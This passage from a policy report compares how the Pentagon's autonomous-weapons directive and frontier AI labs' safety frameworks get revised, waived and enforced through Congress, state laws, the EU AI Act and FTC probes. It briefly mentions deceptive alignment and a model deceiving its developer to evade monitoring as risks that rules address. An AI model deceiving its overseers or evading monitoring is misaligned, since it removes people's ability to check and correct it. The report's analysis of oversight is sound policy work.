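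### The president's 90-day order

The White House ordered the next rewrite in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. The memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive. The previous revision had taken at least eight months. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

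The memorandum doesn't specify which provisions should change, and it never mentions the three reviewers, the exemptions or the waiver. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with the policy in its second section. That policy calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A secretary could cite the first phrase to cut back the senior review and the second to keep it. The memorandum's opening criticizes earlier administrations for imposing "undue bureaucracy", which suggests the White House had the first phrase more in mind.

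The deadlines also come in an awkward order. The secretary of war and the director of national intelligence have 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, a month longer than the secretary has to update the directive. The secretary therefore had to set the policy on weapons before the testing methods were due. The first annual review could correct any mismatch between the two, though the Pentagon might approve a weapon in the meantime.

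The memorandum's terms for AI vendors limit exceptions to one year and require agency heads to report each one in writing. The directive's waiver has no time limit, and adding one would be a simple improvement.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected within a week in a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. After such an accident, a host country might close its bases or airspace to the United States, so an adversary could gain a good deal by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. This argument is stronger than the general worry that rushed weapons fail, because an enemy who could gain from a failure has a reason to look for the flaws that hurried testing misses.

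Gallego asked whether the department had assessed that threat, how it would prevent friendly fire, and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He sent a copy of the letter to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the three officials who review these weapons before development. Gallego asked for answers by June 26 and had not heard back when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

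The senator could not name a safeguard that the department planned to drop, because the memorandum doesn't identify one. Horowitz told NOTUS that possible changes were less of a concern because the military would put reliability first. But commanders have stronger reasons to avoid weapons that attack their own troops than weapons that kill foreign civilians, so his argument applies better to friendly fire than to civilian deaths.

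Some people want the directive rewritten because they think it is too narrow. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software that selects and engages targets, including programs that direct many drones from a headquarters. If the Pentagon adopted that definition and kept the current exemptions, the three officials would have more to review. Just Security favors updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

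Annual review would let the Pentagon fix mistakes in the directive sooner. The directive left a basic term undefined for a decade, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. But with a new edition every year, a sponsor who loses an argument with the reviewers could start lobbying for an exemption in the next one. Sponsors have less to gain by waiting for a rule to change when it stays the same for ten years.

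It is not clear whether the department met its deadline. The official list of directives still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August 2026. As of December 5, 2026, no official text or announcement of a successor had been found, so the 2023 text remains the latest confirmed version. The department may have rewritten the directive without publishing it, since the memorandum doesn't require publication and the department's separate duty to notify Congress of changes doesn't guarantee it.

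Congress could make parts of the directive harder to rewrite by turning them into law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to use the fiscal year 2027 defense bill to set rules for military AI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. If a model in training was about to reach the next safety level and Anthropic's defenses against theft weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, even if a competitor kept going.

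The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the basic promise but dropped the preset tests. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose changes to the policy, and the board would approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic would publish the new text before it took effect. The sponsor of a release therefore also drafted changes to the release rules, but needed the board's agreement to adopt them.

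Anthropic could change its safety rules with little notice, as a small amendment in May 2025 shows. Its third safety level required strong protection against theft of a model's weights. On May 14, the company narrowed that requirement to exclude theft by "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees who had or could request access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level's protections.

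The old text would have required Anthropic to guard Opus 4 against those employees. Outsiders don't know whether the company could have met that requirement, so the amendment may not have changed the release date. The new wording is also reasonable, since a determined engineer with the right access is very hard to stop. But Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023 or 2024. Instead it changed the text a week before the requirement first applied, which gave critics good reason to suspect that it had fitted the standard to the defenses it already had.

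The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause from the third version of its policy. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Apart from a few promises that depend largely on competitors, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier, where it does much of its safety research. The company added that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

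These are serious reasons. A company that comes to believe its promise would do harm shouldn't keep it just to be consistent, and dropping it openly is better than quietly reinterpreting it until it no longer applies. The third version also added public risk reports and outside reviews, which give critics more information.

But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and the argument about pausing alone was already familiar. The main difference by 2026 was that Anthropic might soon have to act on its promise. In the same month, it admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the automated research threshold. There is no public evidence that the old policy would have stopped Claude Opus 4.6 or the next model, but it would have made a pause the default if the company had reached a threshold without adequate safeguards.

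Revisions then came quickly. In July, Anthropic settled on a definition of the automated research threshold that may well be better than the earlier ones, but the company chose it while its own models were doing more and more of its research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its beta framework of December 2023, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop one further only if that rating was high or lower.

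In its April 2025 rewrite, OpenAI stopped rating models with their safeguards in place and dropped the low and medium levels. It can now sell a model with High capability if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI presented the reduction to two levels as a simplification. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI published the rewrite on April 15, 2025, and released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day. The old text probably would not have stopped either model, though the timing looks suspicious. OpenAI found that neither model had reached High in any category it still tracked, and its earlier models had generally scored no more than Medium for persuasion, which the old rule allowed.

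OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the beta framework, the company would first have had to rate the model's risk with safeguards as medium or lower. It might have done so, because people inside the company would have decided how much credit to give the safeguards. But outside experts could have disputed that specific rating more easily than they can show that a company was wrong to call its safeguards sufficient.

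People can also make a rule stricter when they need to. Before Astra's release, OpenAI placed restrictions on it that went beyond what the company's written framework required.

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added to its framework. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In February 2025 the company dropped autonomy as a separate category and added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. That September it added the level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some internal uses. None of these changes is known to have enabled the release of a particular model.

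### Fixing a bad guess or removing an obstacle

The best defense of revision is that the early rules were guesses, and some were bound to be wrong. Carter's staff wrote the 2012 directive before deep learning had transformed image recognition, and Anthropic chose its first thresholds before anyone had built a model close to reaching them. Without revisions, the army might still be arguing that every tank of one model belongs to the same target group, and Google DeepMind would have no threshold for manipulation.

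The argument against revising safety rules is that a rule is needed most when it is hard to follow. A lab gives up nothing by promising in 2023 to pause over a danger it expects years later. The promise starts to matter when a valuable model reaches the threshold, which is also when the lab has the strongest reason to find fault with the wording. If the lab can change the rule at that point, outsiders can learn from the original promise only how the lab meant to behave while it was easy to behave well.

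Both arguments are right about some revisions. A change is easier to trust if the people writing it don't yet know which project it will help and have no stake in that project. The Pentagon's 2023 revision meets both conditions fairly well. A reviewer's staff wrote it, it tightened some rules while relaxing others, and no particular weapon is publicly known to have needed it. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment meets them poorly, since the company relaxed a requirement for its own benefit a few days before that requirement applied. The February 2026 rewrite falls in between. Anthropic argued for it in public and applied it to all its later models, but the company was still releasing itself from its own promise.

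The 2026 order to update the directive weakens one of the Pentagon's advantages over the labs, its reviewers' control over the text of the rules. The under secretary for policy may still write the update, but the president has set the deadline and asked for faster adoption. The reviewers also serve under the president, so controlling the text won't protect them for long if the White House wants a particular weapon.

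A waiting period would address part of the criticism. Anthropic could let stricter rules take effect at once but apply looser ones only to models whose training starts afterward. Under a similar rule at the Pentagon, the army would still need the second approval for a munition in development, even if a new edition exempted that kind of weapon. The drawback is that a project might have to wait because of a requirement everyone now agrees is mistaken. A waiting period would also do little good if the sponsor could repeal it as easily as the rule it protects, so someone else would have to control it.

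## Who can enforce the rules from outside

Directive 3000.09 sets no penalty for breaking it. If the army gave its tank-hunting munition to a brigade without the senior review or a waiver, any punishment would have to come from inside the military. Similarly, an AI lab that skipped its release gate used to answer mainly to its own board and staff. Since 2023, Congress, two states and the European Union have added outside checks. Most require an organization to disclose what it is doing, and very few require it to get permission first.

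### Discipline inside the Pentagon

The secretary of defense could order the brigade to return the munition, freeze the program and remove the officer in charge. Service members who disobey a lawful order or regulation commit an offense under military law, and civilian officials can lose their jobs. But prosecution seems unlikely, because the directive mostly assigns duties to offices, and many of those duties call for judgment. A program manager who had classified the munition as semi-autonomous in writing could say it was an honest mistake.

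The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can both investigate whether offices follow the directive. Either could report embarrassing findings, but neither can take a weapon away from the army. Private citizens would have little chance of enforcing the directive in court, because it is an internal policy and much of the evidence would probably be secret.

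Internal discipline can restrain an officer whose superiors want the rule followed. It does little if the secretary wants the munition in the field, because the deputy secretary can grant a waiver and the department can reissue the directive. Congress can impose limits that the secretary cannot lift.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

So far Congress has mostly asked for information. It added a disclosure duty in each of three consecutive defense authorization acts, the annual laws that set military policy. The information goes to the congressional defense committees (the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees), and none of the three duties guarantees that the public will see it.

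Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, describe the change and explain the reasons for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the department issued its new version on the September 3 deadline, the committees should have heard by October 3, even if no one else was told. But the notice can come after the change, so members who object may have no chance to argue against it before it takes effect.

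Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report, through December 31, 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons rather than on the text of the rules. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the report must include weapons that received a waiver. While Congress was finishing the act, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Pentagon officials were saying little in public about which systems had gone through the review.

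With a yearly report, the army could field a munition just after one report and use it for most of a year before the next. A list of approvals also reveals little about weapons that never reached the three officials. The records of exemptions may stay in Pentagon files unless a committee knows to ask for them.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though the department can attach a classified annex. This fills two gaps in the directive, which doesn't require a written reason or an end date.

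However, the end date is only a forecast. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. They also warn that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports. Suppose the deputy secretary waives the review of the army's munition for a six-month campaign, and the army is still using it four years later. The committees might have only the original notice, with its outdated six-month estimate.

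Once the committees have a notice, they can ask questions, hold hearings or try to cut off money for the weapon. Cutting off money usually requires a law, which needs majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If the committees do nothing, the weapon stays in service.

The older Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the department to do more than notify Congress when a major weapons program goes over budget. The department must also cancel, restructure or recertify the program, and defend its decision. However, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) considers the act poorly enforced.

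Congress can also impose smaller penalties. The Senate's draft of the 2027 defense bill contains several restrictions on officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Congress could restrict travel in the same way for an office that sends its waiver notices late.

### The unfinished 2027 defense bill

That draft would also write the review of autonomous weapons, now a policy, into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central repository for incident reports. The repository would track failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets.

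Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than accidents and engineers can learn from them without anyone getting hurt. Suppose the army's munition locks onto a tracked excavator during an exercise and the operator aborts the attack. People outside the unit might never hear about it unless it goes into a shared record, where officials reviewing a navy drone that uses the same sensor could find it.

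The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's version as codifying the existing review, but the Coons–Reed bill would change who carries it out. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy would lose the vote that office now has in both rounds. A sponsor would need to persuade one official instead of three, and if the sponsor were DARPA, it would be seeking approval from the official it reports to.

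If the final law follows the Coons–Reed bill on this point, the review would be harder to abolish, but weapons would pass it more easily. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would instead require the directive's three officials to jointly verify a weapon before formal development, and would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

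The Coons–Reed bill is stricter than the directive in other respects. It would require a first check before prototyping, which the directive allows without senior review. Verification would have to be repeated every three years. Autonomous weapons that are exempt today would also need verification, unless one of the bill's own exceptions covered them. Those exceptions don't cover jammers and other non-lethal weapons used against equipment, which the directive exempts.

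The bill also defines two levels to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment." A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. These are levels of risk rather than of human judgment, and the definitions don't specify what a commander must do differently at Level 2.

The bill would give the congressional defense committees a veto over exemptions for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary could exempt such a weapon after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then have to notify the committees, and an objection from any one of them within 30 days would block the exemption.

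A binding objection from a congressional committee would be far stronger than a waiver notice, but it might not survive in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A president could therefore treat a committee's objection as advice.

Basumallik and colleagues say the committee's version doesn't directly address the directive's waiver, and they consider it unclear whether the waiver would survive. This matters because a deputy secretary can't waive a statute unless the statute allows it. The Coons–Reed bill has its own waiver, which covers only the updated legal review before fielding. The directive's waiver does almost the reverse, since it leaves the duty of legal review in place.

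The House version is less detailed. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the weapons' use of force. It also calls for guidelines on AI that helps plan operations or recommend targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

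The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House also attached an unrelated and disputed measure on voter eligibility to the text it would send to the Senate. On July 14, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to limit debate on taking up its own bill, short of the 60 votes required. On September 18, POGO reported that the chambers were about to negotiate a joint text, and that the Senate might have only its committee's draft to negotiate from.

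The bill still appeared to be unfinished in November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* referred to it by its Senate number. Since the 1977 fiscal year, such bills have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began on October 1. Until one version becomes law, the codified review and the incident repository remain proposals.

A detailed statute would also be harder to correct. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let the new rules expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to reconsider them. But a sponsor who disliked the review would then know exactly when to lobby against it.

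### Full production has to wait for a report

Congress already has one check on weapons, and the directive doesn't let a deputy secretary waive it. The check is section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code, which applies to major defense acquisition programs, the most expensive class. The department may first build a weapon in small numbers, a stage called low-rate initial production, partly to have something to test. It can't make a final decision to go beyond that stage until testers finish the initial operational tests and the director of operational test and evaluation reports to the secretary and the congressional defense committees.

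The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must give an opinion on whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director can't veto the weapon, and the secretary can order full production even after a damning report. But by then Congress has a written opinion from an official who doesn't work for the service that wants the weapon. The three officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 can block one, but they don't have to send Congress their reasoning before a weapon goes ahead.

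Section 4171 leaves out many of the weapons that concern people most, because a cheap munition or small drone may never cost enough to count as a major program. The section also restricts production but not use. If the department sends a major weapon into operation before the final production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable, but troops can use the weapon before the report is done.

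The director also needs people to examine the tests. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, but the Senate committee's draft would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. With a third of the money and more weapons to cover, the director would have to spend longer on each weapon or examine it less closely. Taking longer would delay production of major weapons, so the services would press for less thorough examinations.

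### What the law requires of the labs

California was the first state to make the labs' safety frameworks legally enforceable. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

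When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, normally every three months. The law bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. These protections matter because employees are often the only people who know whether a company followed its own procedure.

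Suppose OpenAI released a model with High capability without preparing the Safeguards Report that its framework calls for. In 2025, that would have broken a promise. Now California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and much less for the biggest labs. The publicity and the documents a lawsuit could reveal may therefore worry a company more than the fine.

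SB 53 requires a lab's framework to describe how the lab sets capability thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, but the lab chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. This gives labs an incentive to keep their commitments vague. Breaking a firm promise to pause at a threshold can now violate the law, whereas Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" a pause is very hard to break. A lab can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would probably have allowed OpenAI to rewrite its framework the day before releasing two models, as it did in April 2025, if the company had explained the change.

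Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, the act resembles SB 53 but gives companies less time to report incidents. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, a company adopts and follows a safety framework and gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, and it should go ahead only if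 it finds that they are.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
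| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with worldwide revenue of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and require its maker to restrict, withdraw or recall it. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable power over a model. The Commission would usually act after a model's launch, since a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release it.

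The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a lab that knows of no one hurt may not have to report a theft. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Pentagon repository in the Senate's draft would cover near misses more generally.

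There has been little time to see whether these laws work. New York's is not yet in force, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

### Laws against false statements

Older laws apply to the labs as well. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a lab that advertised a safety test it had never run, even without a law written for AI. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

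Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. A subpoena doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, but it serves as a check because investigators can demand records that a company left out of its published reports.

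Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. If a lab told investors that it followed its safety framework while its executives knew otherwise, regulators could penalize it and investors who lost money could sue. Pentagon officials face a similar limit, because it is a federal crime to lie about something important in a document that the law requires an agency to send to Congress. An official who invented an urgent need in a waiver notice would risk prosecution.

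All these laws punish false statements, so they don't reach a dangerous decision that is disclosed truthfully. A lab can announce that it is dropping a safeguard without deceiving anyone, and a deputy secretary who truthfully reports a foolish waiver has met the duty to report it. The laws may also make companies more careful about what they promise, which could stop empty boasts but could also lead labs to replace specific commitments with vague ones.

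### Permission or disclosure

Some members of Congress want the labs to face an approval process more like the Pentagon's. By December 4, 2026, they had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

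Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

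A duty to get approval holds up a release when the regulator can't decide, whereas a power to block lets it go ahead. Suppose a lab wants to release a model on Friday, but the evaluators need another month to find out whether it can attack well-defended computer systems without help. The lab has to wait if it needs approval, but if the government only has the power to block, the model goes on sale on Friday unless the government blocks it first.

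A regulator's power to block a model also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If models needed approval before release, a regulator as unsure about one as OpenAI was about GPT-6 Astra in August could withhold approval until it knew more. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court, where "we can't rule it out" would be a weak argument.

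Requiring a regulator's permission has drawbacks too. The regulator needs experts who could earn far more at the companies they would be judging, and every week of delay keeps a useful model from people who would benefit. An overworked regulator might also start approving everything it receives. The public would then be worse informed than before, because government approval would suggest that somebody had checked. Disclosure is cheaper and lets many people look for mistakes, including rivals and academics whom no regulator would think to hire. But it protects people only if someone reads the material in time and has the power to act on it.

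Timing is easier to fix than expertise. Congress could borrow from section 4171 and forbid a lab to release a new frontier model until an independent evaluator had published an opinion on the company's tests. The evaluator would have no veto, so a chief executive could still release the model after a bad report, but customers, state attorneys general and the lab's board would see the objections before the model was on sale. The rule would also need to set a deadline for the evaluator, because a late report would otherwise block the release without anyone having to justify it.

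## What the Pentagon's review is known to have decided

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of the three officials approving an autonomous weapon, refusing one or making a sponsor change one. The public record is mainly a few statements by Pentagon officials, which became less informative after 2019, and some facts about how particular weapons work.

### What officials have said

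As President Obama's under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, Frank Kendall was one of the three approvers. While still in office, he told Paul Scharre that no weapon had been autonomous enough to trigger the review. "We haven't had anything that was even remotely close to autonomously lethal," he said, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). Kendall had served with Hawk air-defense missiles, which had an automatic mode, so he presumably meant only weapons outside the exempt classes.

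In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said, "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" (Freedberg, 2019, *Fear & Loathing In AI*). The statement followed a clumsy army announcement about a targeting system called ATLAS, which had led to headlines about killing machines. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service also knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, and explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

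Officials stopped answering the question after the January 2023 rewrite. Five days after the date on the new text, an unnamed official told campaigners that the department was constantly discussing which weapons should go to review, but he couldn't comment on individual ones. Michael Horowitz gave a similar answer that summer, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

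In August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy, also unnamed, told DefenseScoop that the department had "started" the process and was putting the new text's rigor into practice. The expert wasn't sure how much more to say because the matter was "not unclassified". In September, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon and did not say whether declining was official policy. In November, a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

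In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security found no reports that the military had authorized an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it wasn't using one.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office reported on a survey of 10 officials working on 10 AI weapons and tools, some of which identify targets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage.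 The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorized posts.

The survey was about a 2021 memo, not the senior review, so it doesn't show whether any weapon went before the three officials. But it suggests that some sponsors would have trouble if they applied. The officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place before a weapon is fielded, and a program whose own staff don't know whether there will be one isn't ready to show that.

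The change from "none" in 2019 to "no comment" in 2023 is only weak evidence that reviews had begun. If the Pentagon answered "none" until a case arrived, its first refusal to answer would reveal the case, so an office that expected cases soon would have a reason to stop answering early. The expert's August remark is stronger evidence because the expert said that something had started, but "that process" could mean either that the three officials were judging a weapon or that the new working group had begun to sort through possible candidates.

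### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to keep pace with China. Journalists asked whether the drones would need the senior review.

Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and that the military had used autonomous weapon systems, such as the Aegis and Phalanx defenses, for decades. Neither remark establishes whether officials had assessed any autonomous weapon. The first would be true even if Replicator included a few drones that hunt for targets themselves, alongside unarmed drones and drones whose operators choose the targets. Aegis and Phalanx are poor precedents for an attack drone because they defend ships and are exempt from the review for that reason. When DefenseScoop asked again whether officials had assessed any autonomous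 weapon, the spokesperson had nothing to add.

Hicks had approved the 2023 directive, was Replicator's most prominent sponsor, and as deputy secretary could waive the review if one of the reviewers asked her to. There is no public evidence that she waived it. But if one of the three officials had objected to a Replicator drone, Hicks, who had promised the drones on a two-year schedule, would have decided whether to overrule that official.

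### Four explanations for the missing record

At least four explanations fit what officials have said, and more than one may be true. The table lists the documents that would support each.

| Explanation | Documents that would support it |
|---|---|
| Developers keep their weapons inside the exemptions | Exemption records for weapons that could select targets by themselves, and design papers in which a sponsor drops an autonomous mode to avoid review |
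| The review deters weak proposals | Working group advice that identifies a serious flaw, followed by the sponsor's decision not to apply |
| The deputy secretary grants waivers | Signed waivers, and notices to Congress for recent ones |
| Reviews happen in secret | Applications with signed approvals or refusals, and matching entries in the annual report to Congress |

Outsiders have none of these documents, but they can compare the explanations with what is known about particular weapons.

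Exemptions are the explanation with the most support. The Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that has defended navy ships since 1980, is exempt even though it can fire by itself. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a sailor normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when more threats are incoming than a person can track. Navy ships have used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

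The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before diving on a target. Just Security reports that earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, but that operators mostly piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive. This use was semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the target.

Swarms are harder to classify. In practice, an operator reportedly approves each attack by Anduril's Altius drones, so that use is semi-autonomous, even though the drones can recognize targets and coordinate a hunt as a group under a single operator. Without that approval, their use would seem to require review by the three officials.

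These cases show that exemptions cover some very capable weapons, but not that anyone designed the weapons to avoid the review. Just Security attributes such limits partly to remaining technical weaknesses, including the risk of hacking and of unexpected interactions with the environment. So a commander might want an operator to choose the targets even if the directive didn't exist.

Some projects may also be too early in development to need approval. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental. DARPA's CODE program, for example, developed software to let a group of drones carry out a mission with little supervision. When Scharre asked whether a person would have to authorize every target, the DARPA official he interviewed said it would depend on the rules of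 engagement. DARPA could build the option of autonomous attack and let others decide whether to use it.

Horowitz says that the mistaken belief that autonomous weapons are banned still discourages developers inside the Pentagon, so the directive has probably stopped some proposals from being submitted. But developers who believe in a ban will drop good designs as readily as bad ones. The review would deter mainly weak proposals only if sponsors knew what it requires and expected the weak ones to fail. The working group could now be telling sponsors this in private, but no example is publicly known.

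Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement could be true even if the Pentagon had waived reviews, because a weapon with a waiver isn't "required" to undergo one. Kendall's account makes waivers unlikely during his time in office, since a weapon that was nowhere near needing a review wouldn't have needed a waiver.

His superior, Robert Work, could grant waivers as deputy secretary from 2014 to 2017. Work told Scharre that he wasn't worried about munitions that search an area and choose their own targets, as long as planners had first estimated the risk to anyone else there. If they were fairly certain that no friendly forces were present, he said, "Let the weapon decide." The senior review exists to examine this kind of weapon. A deputy secretary with that view might have signed a waiver readily, but Work's remarks aren't evidence that he did.

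For later years, waivers remain possible, though they have become harder to hide since Congress began requiring notice of each one.

The August 2023 remark is the best evidence of secret reviews. The Pentagon also has a good reason to keep reviews secret, because an enemy who knows how a weapon chooses its targets can build better decoys. None of the American weapons described above is publicly known to search for its own targets in an attack, so there is no obvious candidate for a past review. One possible future candidate is Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, which Just Security says could eventually become fully autonomous.

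Up to 2019, weapons most likely stayed within the exemptions or in the laboratory, judging by statements from an approver and a spokesperson that nothing had needed the review. From 2023 on, officials may just as plausibly have been reviewing weapons in secret, and the public evidence doesn't strongly favor either explanation.

### What former officials say about the review

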